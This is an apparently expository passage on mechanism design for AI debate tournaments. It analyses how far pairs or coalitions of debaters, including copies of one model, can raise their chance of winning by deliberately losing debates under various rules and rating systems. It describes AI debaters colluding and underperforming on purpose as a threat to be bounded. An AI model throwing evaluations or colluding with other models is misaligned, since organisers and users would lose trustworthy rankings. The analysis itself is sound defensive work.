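We also need to check that different brackets where the fix helps lead to different harmless ones, since otherwise there might be too few harmless brackets to match them. The first exchange is easy to undo, because k is the first opponent in the new bracket that beats j, and its position shows which parts to swap back. The second exchange can be ambiguous. On its way to k, i may meet another opponent that could also beat j, and then we can't tell which of them is k.

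Schneider and colleagues solve this by also making smaller exchanges. Whenever i has an early opponent that could beat j, they swap that opponent, together with its part of the bracket, for the one j met in the same round. Since j beat all of its own early opponents, k is now the first debater on i's path that can beat j, which makes the exchange reversible.

A bracket from the first exchange also can't coincide with one from the second, because k meets j before either can meet i in the first, and k meets i before either can meet j in the second. Each bracket in which the pair gains therefore has two harmless brackets that it shares with no other such bracket, so the pair gains in at most a third of all brackets. It gains at most one title in each of those, so its average gain is at most 1/3. Schneider and colleagues also showed that the bound holds when the results of debates are uncertain.

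The 1/3 is an average over all possible draws, so it applies only before the bracket is known. Once the bracket is public, the pair can see whether fixing their match would help, and in some brackets it can raise their joint chance of winning from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible. That is awkward in sport, where athletes and spectators have to make plans, but an AI tournament could easily draw each round's pairings just before the round begins.

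### King of the Hill and Death Match

Two newer rules also achieve 1/3, with shorter proofs. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* introduced *Randomized King of the Hill*. The rule picks a random remaining debater, called the prince. If the prince beats everyone else remaining, it wins the tournament. Otherwise, the rule eliminates the prince and everyone it beats, then picks another prince from those left.

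To see why a fix gains at most 1/3, let u and v be the partners, and consider the group containing u, v and everyone who beats at least one of them. A prince from outside this group loses to both partners, so it removes neither. Only the first prince from inside the group matters.

If only u and v are left in the group by then, they beat everyone else who remains, and one of them will win the title whatever the result of their own debate. Otherwise the group still has at least three members, all equally likely to become prince. A prince other than u or v removes at least one of the partners, and the result of their debate has no effect. If u or v is the prince, the pair does better if the prince lost their debate, because the other partner then stays in. They can fix the debate in only one direction, so the fix helps only if one particular partner becomes prince, which has a probability of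 at most 1/3.

King of the Hill also produces better winners than the bracket. One debater *covers* another if it beats that debater and everyone who beats it also beats the other. A covered debater is clearly worse than the one that covers it, yet it can win a bracket. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* gives an example with eight debaters, A to H. A beats only B, C and E. H beats A, B, C and E and loses only to D, F and G, which also beat A, so H covers A. But if H loses to D, F or G in the first round, A can win the title by meeting B, C and E in turn.

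This can't happen under King of the Hill because A never outlasts H. Any prince that beats H also beats A, and if H itself becomes prince, A is eliminated along with it.

An even simpler rule, *Randomized Death Match*, draws two of the remaining debaters at random, eliminates the loser of their debate, and repeats until one is left. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) introduced the rule and proved the 1/3 bound for it. If the organisers hold each debate only when its pair is drawn, the rule needs n − 1 debates, the same number as a bracket.

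Dinev and Weinberg (2023), in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match*, calculate the chances one elimination at a time. In the four-debater example, the first draw is equally likely to be any of the six debates. B's chance of the title comes from adding up the possibilities:

- A goes out first with probability 1/6, since it loses only to B. The other three form a cycle, so B's chance is then 1/3.
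- C goes out first with probability 2/6. That too leaves a cycle and a chance of 1/3 for B.
- D goes out first with probability 2/6, and B is then sure to win.
- B goes out first with probability 1/6.

B's total chance of winning is 1/18 + 2/18 + 6/18 = 1/2. The same method gives A 5/18, D 1/6 and C 1/18. Together, B and D have a 2/3 chance, so D's throw again gains the pair 1/3. Unlike in the bracket, though, D gives up a real chance of its own to win.

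The general bound follows from considering which draws can eliminate u or v. Suppose first that outsiders beat u or v in at least two debates. If the draw picks any of those debates first, one of the partners is eliminated and their own debate never takes place. The fix therefore has an effect only if the draw picks the debate between u and v first, and at least two other debates are each just as likely to be picked first.

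If only one debate with an outsider is a threat, for example because w beats u but loses to v, two draws again make the fix irrelevant. A debate between w and u eliminates u. A debate between w and v eliminates w, and then nobody left can beat either partner. The odds are at least two to one against the fix at every stage of the tournament, so it matters with probability at most 1/3.

Dinev and Weinberg observe that all the proofs of the 1/3 bound follow this outline, with two cases in which the pair gains nothing for each case in which it gains from fixing the debate. Ding and colleagues recently proved the bound for Death Match in a different way, through a stronger result that limits the pair's gain in proportion to its original chance of winning.

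### Why counting wins does worse

The Copeland rule, which counts wins, has the worst possible guarantee against pairs. Take five debaters in a circle, each of which beats the next two:

- 1 beats 2 and 3.
- 2 beats 3 and 4.
- 3 beats 4 and 5.
- 4 beats 5 and 1.
- 5 beats 1 and 2.

Everyone has two wins, and a random tie-break gives each debater a 1/5 chance of winning the tournament. If debater 1 deliberately loses to debater 2, debater 2 has three wins and nobody else has more than two. The pair's joint chance rises from 2/5 to 1, a gain of 3/5.

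A cleverer tie-break would not help. Each debater belongs to two of the five neighbouring pairs, from 1 and 2 round to 5 and 1, so the pairs' combined chances of winning add up to 2. At least one pair must therefore have a combined chance of 2/5 or less, and that pair can break the tie in the same way. With a larger odd number n of debaters in a circle, the gain is at least 1 − 2/n. For an even n, adding a debater that loses to everyone to a circle of n − 1 gives a gain of at least 1 − 2/(n − 1). In a tournament of 20, like the one Khan and colleagues ran, the worst-case gain is therefore at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

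This fix doesn't produce an undefeated debater, since 2 has still lost to 5. Condorcet consistency doesn't constrain the rule before or after the throw. The whole gain comes from how the rule counts wins, because a debater needs only one more win than anyone else to win the tournament, and a fix can provide that margin.

A complete tie among 20 debaters is very unlikely, so a gain of 0.89 is a poor guide to an ordinary tournament. Smaller ties are a more realistic worry. If three debaters share first place and one of them lost to an ally far down the table, the ally can reverse that result and raise its partner's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1. Such ties are less likely if organisers count every debate, as Cao and Zhao did, rather than only who won each pairing.

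### The same fix under different rules

Each rule has its own worst case, but rules can be compared directly by applying the same fix to the same results. Schneider and colleagues use what they call the superman–kryptonite tournament. Debater 1 beats everyone except the last debater, who beats only debater 1. In every other debate, the lower-numbered debater wins. The four-debater example has the same structure, with B as superman and D as kryptonite.

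In a tournament of eight debaters, debater 1 beats six opponents and loses only to debater 8. If debater 8 throws that debate, debater 1 is undefeated and is certain to win the title under any Condorcet-consistent rule. The pair's gain is then 1 minus their previous combined probability of winning the title.

Three more rules, which Altman and Kleinberg discuss, belong in the comparison:

- The *top cycle rule* finds the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and picks one of them at random.
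- The *iterative Condorcet rule* removes debaters at random until one of those left beats all the others.
- The *random caterpillar* puts the debaters in a random order. The first two debate, the winner meets the third, and so on to the end of the line.

Direct calculation for the eight debaters gives these figures:

| Rule | Chance of 1 before the fix | Chance of 8 before the fix | Pair's gain here | Worst case over all tournaments |
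|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 | approaches 1 |
| Copeland, random tie-break | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | approaches 1 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 27/56 | 1/28 | 0.48 | at least 1/2 in the limit |
| Random caterpillar | 27/56 | 1/8 | 0.39 | at least 1/2 in the limit |
| Death Match | 3/4 | 1/28 | 0.21 | 1/3 |
| Random bracket | 6/7 | 0 | 0.14 | 1/3 |
| King of the Hill | 3/4 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 1/3 |
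| Random debate | 3/14 | 1/28 | 0 | 0 |

The top cycle rule does badly because the single upset gives all eight debaters the same chance of winning. Debater 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on down to 8, which beats 1, so no smaller group beats everyone outside it. Even debater 7, whose only win is against 8, has the same chance as debater 1. Under the Copeland rule, 1 and 2 tie with six wins each, and the throw breaks the tie.

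Under the iterative Condorcet rule, the pair misses the title if debater 1 goes out before debater 8 while anyone else is still in, which has a probability of 27/56, or 0.48. In the caterpillar, 8 knocks out 1 if 8 comes later in the line than 1, or if 8 comes first and 1 second. This happens in 29 of every 56 orders. In seven of those 29, 8 comes last and wins the title, so the pair misses out in 22 of 56, or 0.39. The 2016 paper's proof for this rule agrees with that count, but its theorem as printed has n − 3 in a numerator where the proof has n − 2, and so would give 23/56, or 0.41.

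In a bracket, 8 can eliminate 1 only if they meet in the first round, because 8 loses to everyone else. Debater 1 has seven equally likely first opponents, so the probability is 1/7. Under King of the Hill, the pair misses the title only if 8 is the first prince, because 8 then removes both 1 and itself, and 2 beats everyone left. If 1 is the first prince, it removes everyone but 8, so 8 wins. If any other debater is the first prince, it removes 8 and leaves 1 unbeaten. Under Death Match, the pair misses the title only if the debate between 1 and 8 is selected while at least one other debater remains.

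These elimination rules do well here because debater 8 is weak and is usually eliminated before it can damage its partner. The effect grows with the number of debaters. With 16 debaters arranged in the same way, the bracket's figure drops to 1/15 and King of the Hill's to 1/16, while the Copeland rule stays at 1/2 and the top cycle rule rises to 7/8.

Small fields are less favourable. With four debaters, the same fix gains 1/3 under both the bracket and Death Match, which is the most any fix can gain, and 1/4 under King of the Hill. So the bracket's lead over Death Match in the table is specific to this set of results.

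The rules also differ in how much the debater that loses on purpose gives up. In the bracket, 8 has no chance of the title, so it gives up nothing by throwing the debate. Under King of the Hill, it gives up a 1/8 chance of the title to raise its partner's chance from 3/4 to 1. Throwing the debate raises the pair's combined chance under both rules, but only a debater that cares about its partner's success would do it under King of the Hill.

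## Larger coalitions and how much a debater will give up for an ally

The limit of 1/3 applies only to pairs. A pair controls one debate, but a developer that enters seven versions of a model controls the 21 debates among them, and no rule that always declares an undefeated debater the winner can hold large coalitions to 1/3. The limit also doesn't account for how much a debater gives up by losing on purpose. It might give up nothing if the other debater is a copy of the same model, but it would give up a lot if the other is a rival, and different rules suit the two cases.

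### A lower bound for every coalition size

Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2017) extended the limit α from pairs to coalitions of up to k debaters, who can fix all the debates among themselves. The corresponding guarantee is called *k-SNM-α*.

The case k = 3 uses the earlier circle of five debaters, in which each beats the next two. Debater 3 loses only to 1 and 2, so if both throw their debates to it, it beats everyone and must win the title. Any three neighbours in the circle can do the same. There are five such trios and each debater belongs to three of them, so the trios' joint chances of winning add up to 3. At least one trio therefore starts with a chance of 3/5 or less and can raise that chance by at least 2/5 by colluding.

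For any k, the circle has 2k − 1 debaters, each of which beats the next k − 1. A debater and the k − 1 others that beat it form a coalition that can make it undefeated. There are 2k − 1 of these coalitions and each debater belongs to k of them, so at least one has a joint chance of k/(2k − 1) or less. Hence

α ≥ 1 − k/(2k − 1) = (k − 1)/(2k − 1).

The bound is 1/3 for pairs, 2/5 for trios and 3/7 for coalitions of four, and it approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow. For a coalition of seven, the number of GPT-4-Turbo variants in Khan and colleagues' tournament, it is 6/13, or about 0.46.

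Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule reaches this bound for every k, as the random bracket does for pairs. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* disproved this by showing that, for a large enough coalition, no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain even to 1/2.

The proof assumes that such a rule exists and applies it to a small tournament after replacing each debater with a large odd number of copies. The copies of one debater form a circle like the one above. To make a copy of debater i undefeated, a coalition needs all the copies of every debater that beats i, but only just over half of i's own copies. With enough copies, the combined chance of winning of the debaters that beat i, plus half of i's chance, must therefore be at least 1/2. Only one set of probabilities meets this condition for every i, so only one rule needs checking. A computer search found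 a six-debater tournament in which three debaters can gain more than 1/2 under that rule. With 313 copies of each debater, the tournament has 1,878 debaters and the coalition has 939.

A coalition of 939 sports teams is unlikely. It would be much easier to assemble that many copies of a language model, but a round robin of that size would still take almost 1.8 million pairings.

The only known rule that limits coalitions of every size at once also uses the candidate rule. It applies the candidate rule with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws the winner at random from the whole field, unless somebody is undefeated. No coalition can add more than 2/3 to its chance of winning under this combined rule. A coalition that can create an undefeated member already has a chance of at least 1/2 under the candidate rule, and therefore at least 1/3 overall, so it can gain at most 2/3. A coalition that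 can't create one has no influence on the random draw, so it can gain only through the candidate rule, which decides the title 2/3 of the time. However, the combined rule isn't monotone, so a debater with no allies can sometimes raise its own chance by losing.

### The best known rules for three or more

Dinev and Weinberg gave the first monotone rule that limits a trio's gain to less than 1. They proved that a trio can gain at most 31/60, or about 0.52, under Death Match, which repeatedly draws two debaters and eliminates the loser. They also found a five-debater tournament in which a trio gains exactly that much.

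Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024), in *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, lowered the figure to 1/2 with a rule called SignificantOnly. A trio can make one of its members undefeated only if that member has lost once or twice, so the rule gives fixed chances of winning to debaters with one or two losses and to those that beat them. For example, if nobody has exactly one loss but somebody has two, each debater with two losses and each debater that beat one of them gets a 1/6 chance, and the others split the rest. Larger chances would tempt coalitions to throw debates to get into the favoured group. If everyone has lost at least three times, the rule draws the winner at random from the whole field.

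Adding a sixth debater that loses to everyone in the circle of five shows the drawback of this rule. The five debaters in the circle each get a 1/6 chance of winning, which leaves 1/6 for the sixth. An organiser who wanted to find the best debater would be unlikely to accept a rule that gives all six the same chance. Three neighbours in the circle start with a combined chance of 1/2 and can raise it to 1, so the limit of 1/2 on their gain is exact for this rule.

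Mikšaník and colleagues also gave the first explicit family of monotone rules with a limit below 1 for every k. Each rule in the family is a random bracket in which d debaters meet at a time. If one of them beats the other d − 1, it advances, and otherwise the rule picks one of the d at random. For a coalition of k ≤ d debaters, the gain is at most

1 − 2 · d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1)/d^(k+1).

The draw puts all k members in different branches, so that they can't meet before the final, with probability at least d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1)/d^k. If at least two members reach the final and no finalist beats all the others, the random pick already gives the coalition a chance of at least 2/d, so a fix can add at most 1 − 2/d. For every other draw, the proof uses the worst case, a gain of 1. The resulting limits are weak. The best limit for trios is about 0.81, when five debaters meet at a time.

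| Coalition size | No rule can do better than | Best known monotone rule | Best known rule if it need not be monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/7 | about 0.90 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 6/13 | about 0.97 | 2/3 |
| All sizes at once | more than 1/2 | none known | 2/3 |

For trios, the best possible limit therefore lies between 2/5 and 1/2. Mikšaník and colleagues showed how a good rule for a small field could narrow the gap. Their method splits a large field into 25 equal groups, picks a finalist from each, and applies the small-field rule to the finalists. Three conspirators usually land in different groups. A rule for 25 debaters that held trios to 2/5, and always chose from the smallest set of debaters who each beat everyone outside it, would give a limit of 0.496 for larger fields. But finding such a rule by brute force is infeasible, because a round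 robin of 25 has 300 debates and so 2^300 possible sets of results.

### Several entries from one owner

Coalition members usually have to find and trust one another, but an owner with several entries has a coalition from the start. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* gives the example of a company that sponsors two teams in an eSports tournament and wants either of them to win. The company wants to maximise exactly the joint probability that α measures. It needs no side payments, and it loses nothing when one team gives up its chance for the other. An organiser should therefore set k to at least the largest number of entries from any one owner. This precaution matters only if the owner wants to win. Khan and colleagues and Reedi and colleagues entered every debater in the tournaments they ran, and had no stake in which one came first.

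An owner can also enter identical copies, each of which beats and loses to the same outsiders. Dinev and Weinberg studied this under Death Match, where it works badly. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and A's owner enters m copies of A. The probability that one of them wins is then

2m/((m + 1)(m + 2)).

The copies' combined chance of winning is 1/3 with one copy, 1/3 with two, and 15% with ten. Only B can eliminate C, but every copy of A beats B, so B tends to go out early when there are many copies. Dinev and Weinberg proved that the copies' combined chance falls towards zero as their number grows, unless the original is undefeated. Fixing debates among the copies doesn't help, because whichever copy loses, an identical one remains.

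Other rules reward copying. The top cycle rule, which draws a winner at random from the smallest group that beats everyone outside it, would give ten copies of A a combined 10/12 chance of winning. Death Match protects against copying only if the copies are truly alike. Versions of a model with different drafting settings may beat different opponents, and then only the general limits for coalitions apply.

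### When a small increase is a large one

An additive limit does little when the coalition starts with a small chance of winning. In an evenly matched field of 20, a pair has a joint chance of 0.1, and a limit of 1/3 would let it reach 0.43.

Such a limit can be misleading, as the random bracket shows. In the earlier four-debater example, C beats only D and D beats only B, so neither can win a bracket that takes two wins. But if C throws its debate to D, D wins the title whenever the draw pairs C with D and A with B, because it then meets B in the final. Fixing that one debate raises the pair's chance of winning the title from 0 to 1/3, yet the gain is still within the bracket's additive limit.

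Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, proposed limiting the ratio instead. Let r_S(T) be the joint chance of a coalition S under the results T. A rule is *k-MNM-δ*, short for multiplicatively non-manipulable, if

r_S(T′) ≤ δ · r_S(T)

for every coalition of up to k debaters and every way of fixing its internal debates. The random bracket satisfies this for no finite δ. Nor can any Condorcet-consistent rule have δ below 3/2 for pairs, because in a three-way cycle some pair has a chance of at most 2/3 and can raise it to 1. Pennock and colleagues designed a rule with δ = 3.5. It gives each debater a score that grows roughly geometrically with its number of wins, then chooses a winner with probabilities proportional to the scores.

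In September 2026, Ding and colleagues proved that the much simpler Death Match achieves the optimal 3/2. In the four-debater example, C and D start with a joint chance of 2/9 under this rule, and C's throw raises it by a factor of exactly 3/2, to 1/3.

The proof looks at the first elimination. Suppose that i would beat j but throws the debate. Then i loses one more debate, so it is more likely to go out first and leave j to carry on alone. If i already loses to two or more others, the number of draws that eliminate it rises by at most half. If i loses only to one other debater, x, the number doubles, but the draws in which x goes out first make up for this, because i would then beat everyone who remains and the pair would be certain of the title without a throw. If x can't go out because it is undefeated, the pair has no chance either way. The same argument applies to the smaller field after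 each elimination.

### The selfishness parameter λ

Both α and δ treat the partners as if they had a single interest, but collusion in sport is rarer than this would suggest. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, list some reasons: the winner may not share the prize as promised, and the loser may be punished by the organisers or lose reputation. They therefore introduced a selfishness parameter, λ, which is the number of units of joint gain a debater demands for each unit of its own winning probability that it gives up.

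Suppose losing a debate on purpose would cut a debater's chance of the title from 10% to 6% and raise its ally's from 30% to 50%. The debater gives up 4 percentage points and its ally gains 20, so the pair's combined chance rises by 16 points, or four for each point the debater gives up. A debater with λ = 3 would agree to this and one with λ = 5 would refuse, because a debater values its own chance λ + 1 times as much as its ally's.

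A monotone rule is *2-NM_λ* if no debater with that much selfishness ever has a reason to throw a debate to an ally. When i throws a debate to j, the rule must satisfy

(j's gain) ≤ (λ + 1) × (i's loss).

Copies of a model that share a goal would have a λ near 0, because a win by either copy serves that goal equally well. At λ = 0 the condition requires that fixing a debate never raise the pair's joint chance of winning. This is exact immunity to pairs, which no Condorcet-consistent rule can provide. Rivals would have a large λ. As λ grows without limit, a debater will throw a debate only if doing so doesn't lower its own chance of winning the tournament, and Altman and Kleinberg had already found Condorcet-consistent rules that prevent this.

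The three-way cycle gives a lower bound on λ. If A throws its debate to B, B becomes undefeated and its chance rises from p_B to 1, while A gives up p_A. The rule must therefore satisfy 1 − p_B ≤ (λ + 1)p_A. Adding this to the matching conditions for the other two pairs gives 3 − 1 ≤ λ + 1, so λ must be at least 1. With equal chances, each thrower gives up 1/3 to gain its ally 2/3, a trade that a debater with λ = 1 would only just refuse. Pennock and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that some monotone, Condorcet-consistent rule works for λ = 1 in fields of any size. They found suitable rules by computer for up to six debaters.

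### Making an upset worth keeping

None of the older rules came close to this. Collusion is hardest to prevent when a weak debater's only important win is over the favourite, because the weak debater can remove the favourite's one loss while giving up little. In the earlier superman–kryptonite tournament with eight debaters, debater 1 beats everyone except debater 8, which beats nobody else. Under Death Match, debater 8 can give up its 1/28 chance of winning to raise debater 1's by 1/4, seven times as much. Only a λ of at least 6 would stop it. With n debaters, λ must be at least n − 2, so even a debater with λ = 17 would throw the debate in a field of 20. In this example, a rule that draws the winner at random whenever nobody is undefeated does as well as Death Match.

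No λ is large enough for the random bracket, where debater 8 gives up nothing by throwing its debate. No λ is large enough for King of the Hill either, in a different tournament with five debaters where the lower-numbered debater wins every debate, except that 4 and 5 both beat 1. Debater 5 can't win the title, but it can raise debater 1's chance from 2/5 to 1/2 by throwing their debate.

Pennock and colleagues found the first rule with a fixed λ in 2025. Their earlier score counted only a debater's own wins, so a weak debater had almost nothing to lose by helping the favourite. The new score also counts the wins of each opponent the debater beat. A weak debater that beats the favourite therefore has a real chance of winning the title, and it would have to give up that chance to help the favourite. The rule works with λ = 11 for any number of debaters.

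Ding and colleagues reduced this to λ = 2 in 2026 by giving bonuses to the debaters most worth bribing, those that beat a rival with no other loss. Their rule works as follows when nobody is undefeated:

1. Give each debater a strength of 1 for one loss, 1/3 for two, 1/9 for three, and so on.
2. Multiply the debater's own strength by 1.5 and add the strengths of everyone it beat.
3. Add a bonus for beating a debater that has lost only once. If there is one such debater, the bonus is 89/36, or about 2.5. If there are two, the one that beat the other gets 13/6, and the debater that beat that one gets 17/12. If there are three, they form a cycle and get 7/6 each.
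4. Divide every score by 143/12 to get a probability, and share whatever is left equally among all debaters.

Ding and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help calculate the parameters and report that they verified the results themselves.

In the eight-debater example, debaters 1 and 2 have one loss each. Debater 1 gets a bonus for beating debater 2, and debater 8 gets one for beating debater 1. The chances of winning the title are then about 0.45 for debater 1, 0.22 for debater 8 and 0.18 for debater 2. If debater 8 throws its debate, it gives up 0.22 to raise debater 1's chance by 0.55. The joint gain is about 1.5 per unit given up, compared with 6 under Death Match, so a debater with λ = 2 would refuse. But debater 8, which has lost six of its seven debates, is now more likely to win the title than debater 2, which has lost one.

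### No rule is best on every measure

Ding and colleagues also worked out how the three measures are related. For any coalition size k,

k-NM_λ ⇒ k-MNM-(1 + λ) ⇒ k-SNM-λ/(1 + λ).

The first implication holds because the members of a coalition can't give up more probability than they have. If their joint gain is at most λ times what they give up, it is at most λ times their original chance, so their final chance is at most 1 + λ times the original. The second holds because a coalition whose final chance is at most δ times the original gains at most a fraction 1 − 1/δ of its final chance. Since the final chance is at most 1, the gain is at most 1 − 1/δ, which equals λ/(1 + λ) when δ = 1 + λ.

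The converse of each implication is false. The random bracket has the best possible α but no finite δ, and Death Match has the best possible δ but needs a λ that grows with the number of debaters.

A guarantee for λ = 2 therefore implies only a factor of 3 and an additive limit of 2/3, which is twice the additive limit for the random bracket and Death Match. An example from Ding and colleagues shows that the bonus rule is in fact weak in this respect. In a large field, one debater has lost only once, to an opponent that is otherwise average. As the field grows, their joint chance approaches 0.42. Fixing their debate raises it to 1, so the pair gains about 0.58.

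| Rule | Additive limit α for pairs | Factor δ for pairs | Selfishness λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bracket | 1/3 | no limit | none is enough |
| Death Match | 1/3 | 3/2 | at least n − 2 |
| Win-strength rule (2025) | at most 11/12 | at most 12 | at most 11 |
| Bonus rule (2026) | between 0.58 and 2/3 | at most 3 | 2 |
| Best possible under Condorcet consistency | 1/3 | 3/2 | at least 1 |

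Even a rule that worked for λ = 1 might not match Death Match on the other measures, because the general implications would guarantee only α = 1/2 and δ = 2.

The choice of rule therefore depends on who the debaters are. Pennock and colleagues point out that λ describes the competitors' behaviour, so a rule built for selfish debaters may be the wrong choice for debaters that value each other's success as much as their own. Death Match is safer than the bonus rule for several copies with one owner, because it limits what any pair can gain, however willing its members are to sacrifice themselves. The bonus rule suits rivals who might occasionally do each other a favour, because it gives a pair no reason to fix its debate if each member values its own chance at least three times as much as the other's.

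## Full rankings and ratings instead of a single winner

Most AI debate tournaments publish a ranking or a list of ratings, and places below first can matter too. The theorems about a single winner assume that only first place has value. When lower places also have value, even an undefeated debater can trade away surplus wins to move others up or down. Ratings limit what a debater can gain for itself, but only if results don't affect who debates whom.

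### Reordering others at no cost

A debater may try to influence its own place in the ranking, an ally's place or a rival's place. Its own place is the easiest to protect from manipulation. If the organisers rank debaters by number of wins, throwing a debate can't improve the thrower's place, for the same reason that the Copeland rule is monotone.

The other two preferences are harder to deal with. Take five debaters with these results:

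- A beats B, C, D and E.
- B beats C and E.
- C beats D.
- D beats B and E.
- E beats C.

Suppose A throws its debate to C.

| | Wins if everyone tries | Place | Wins after the throw | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | first | 3 | first |
| B | 2 | joint second | 2 | joint second |
| C | 1 | joint fourth | 2 | joint second |
| D | 2 | joint second | 2 | joint second |
| E | 1 | joint fourth | 1 | last |

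A is still the sole leader, C has moved up to joint second, and E is now alone at the bottom. If the top three go on to another event and a random draw breaks ties, C's chance of qualifying rises from zero to 2/3, while B's and D's chances each fall from 1 to 2/3. A might do this to help C or to hurt B, D or E. A could agree to it even with a very large selfishness parameter λ, because it gives up none of its chance of first place.

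A can throw the debate safely only because the rule counts wins and A had more than it needed. Under a random bracket, A would risk the title because it could then lose to C. In Cao and Zhao's results, DeepSeek V3 led by 41 wins, so it could have thrown 40 debates to models below second place and still come first.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

Many leaderboards rank by rating instead of by wins. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each debater i a strength θ_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

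p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The fitted ratings are the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If w_ij is the number of debates that i won against j, and n_ij is the number the two held, the fit maximises the sum of w_ij log p_ij over all ordered pairs. Setting the derivative for each debater to zero gives one equation per debater:

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij p_ij.

The left side is the number of debates i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Only differences in strength matter, so adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change the predictions. Multiplying θ by about 174 puts it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

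The ratings are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every debater to every other. An undefeated debater has no finite rating, because a higher one would always fit the results better. A in the example would have this problem, but it is rare when each pair holds dozens of debates.

If every pair holds the same number of debates, as in a full round robin, the Bradley–Terry model ranks debaters by total wins. A debater with a higher rating has a higher expected score against every common opponent, and an expected score above half against any lower-rated debater, so it must also have more wins. Compared with counting wins, the model adds information about the distances between debaters.

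### Why a thrown debate never helps the thrower's rating

Let debater a throw a debate to debater b, with the schedule fixed. To see what happens to the ratings, move a small amount δ of credit from a to b and write Δθ_i for the resulting change in each rating. The fitting equations become

Σ_j c_ij (Δθ_i − Δθ_j) = change in i's wins, where c_ij = n_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij).

The right side is −δ for a, +δ for b and zero for everyone else.

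These are the equations of an electrical network. Each pair of debaters that has met is joined by a wire with conductance c_ij, the rating changes are voltages, and a current of δ enters at b and leaves at a. At any other debater, the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, so that debater's voltage is a weighted average of its neighbours' voltages. An average can't lie above or below all of the values that go into it. The highest voltage must therefore be at b and the lowest at a:

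Δθ_a ≤ Δθ_x ≤ Δθ_b for every debater x.

A whole debate is a series of small transfers. The conductances change from one transfer to the next, but the inequality holds for each. So throwing a debate can never raise a debater's rating relative to anyone else's, and no debater gains more from it than the opponent that wins.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) proved this in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* for a wider class of models, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal distribution. Under their condition, which they also call monotonicity, an extra win for one alternative over another must strengthen the winner and weaken the loser relative to every other alternative. They credit the easier Bradley–Terry case to a 2014 paper by González-Díaz and colleagues.

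### How two bystanders can change places

The inequality puts bystanders somewhere between a and b, but it doesn't keep them in order. Suppose A and B have split 20 debates evenly. X has met only A and won 11 debates out of 20. Y has met only B and won 10 out of 20. If A throws two of its debates to B, the score between them becomes 12–8, and the ratings relative to A's change as follows:

| | Before | After |
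|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +70 |
| X | +35 | +35 |
| Y | 0 | +70 |

X was 35 points ahead of Y and is now about 35 behind, although neither took part in the thrown debates. Y's rating depends on B's, so it rises when B's does. A hasn't lost any ground to X, so if the only goal was to push X below Y, A has achieved it with little loss.

This can't happen in a full round robin with equal numbers of debates, because the order depends only on each debater's own wins. With incomplete schedules, the problem isn't limited to the Bradley–Terry model. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) proves that no ranking method for arbitrary schedules can both ignore irrelevant matches and be self-consistent. Self-consistency means, roughly, that a competitor with equally good results against stronger opponents must rank higher. A method that accounts for opponents' strength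 therefore has to let matches between other competitors affect the order.

Sparse schedules make ratings less precise, and they also let each thrown debate shift the ratings more. Suppose 20 equally strong debaters hold 582 debates per pairing, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament, and one of them throws a tenth of the debates in one pairing. In a round robin of 190 pairings, this widens the gap between the two debaters' ratings by about 7 Elo points. With only 40 pairings, the number in that tournament, the average effect is about 33 points. These figures come from Foster's theorem, a standard result on resistor networks, which makes the average effect proportional to (n − 1) divided by the number of pairings, where n is the number of debaters.

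Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, ran an arena that meets the assumption of a fixed schedule. Nine AI systems and a group of ten experienced human debaters, rated as one entry, debated in random pairs, so no entry could influence its next opponent by losing. The ratings came from a Bradley–Terry fit that gives clearer verdicts more weight. With three votes per debate, a 3–0 result counts about 0.95 and a 2–1 result about 0.73. A throw still moves credit from the thrower to its opponent, so the inequality still holds. But a heavy loss helps an ally more than a narrow one does, and it also does more damage to the thrower's own rating.

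The arena held only 200 debates for 45 possible pairings, so systems not involved in strategic losing or collusion could easily swap ranks. In the ranking by an automatic judge, fewer than two points separated the top two systems.

### Elo ratings and the memory of a loss

Elo ratings use the same kind of curve but change after every debate. The usual update, which *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) adapts to programming contests, is

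new R_i = R_i + K(S − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected score, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Chess organisations usually use K values between 10 and 40.

A lower rating makes later wins worth more, so one might hope to lose early and earn back more than the loss cost. Suppose that the later schedule, results and opponents' ratings stay the same. Right after the thrown debate, the debater's rating is K points lower than it would have been after a win. Call the current gap g. In the next debate, the lower rating reduces the expected score, which recovers part of the gap. The curve for E is steepest between equal opponents, where its slope is ln(10)/1600, so the debater recovers at most

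K × g × ln(10)/1600.

This is less than g as long as K is below 1600/ln(10), or about 695, and ordinary systems use a much smaller K. Below that limit, the gap shrinks with each debate but never closes or reverses, so the early loss can't leave the debater with a higher rating later.

The gap fades, however. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents, each debate removes about 4.6% of what remains, so half is gone after 15 debates. The beneficiary's advantage fades in the same way, so two allies would do best if the thrower had many debates left and the beneficiary was in its last one.

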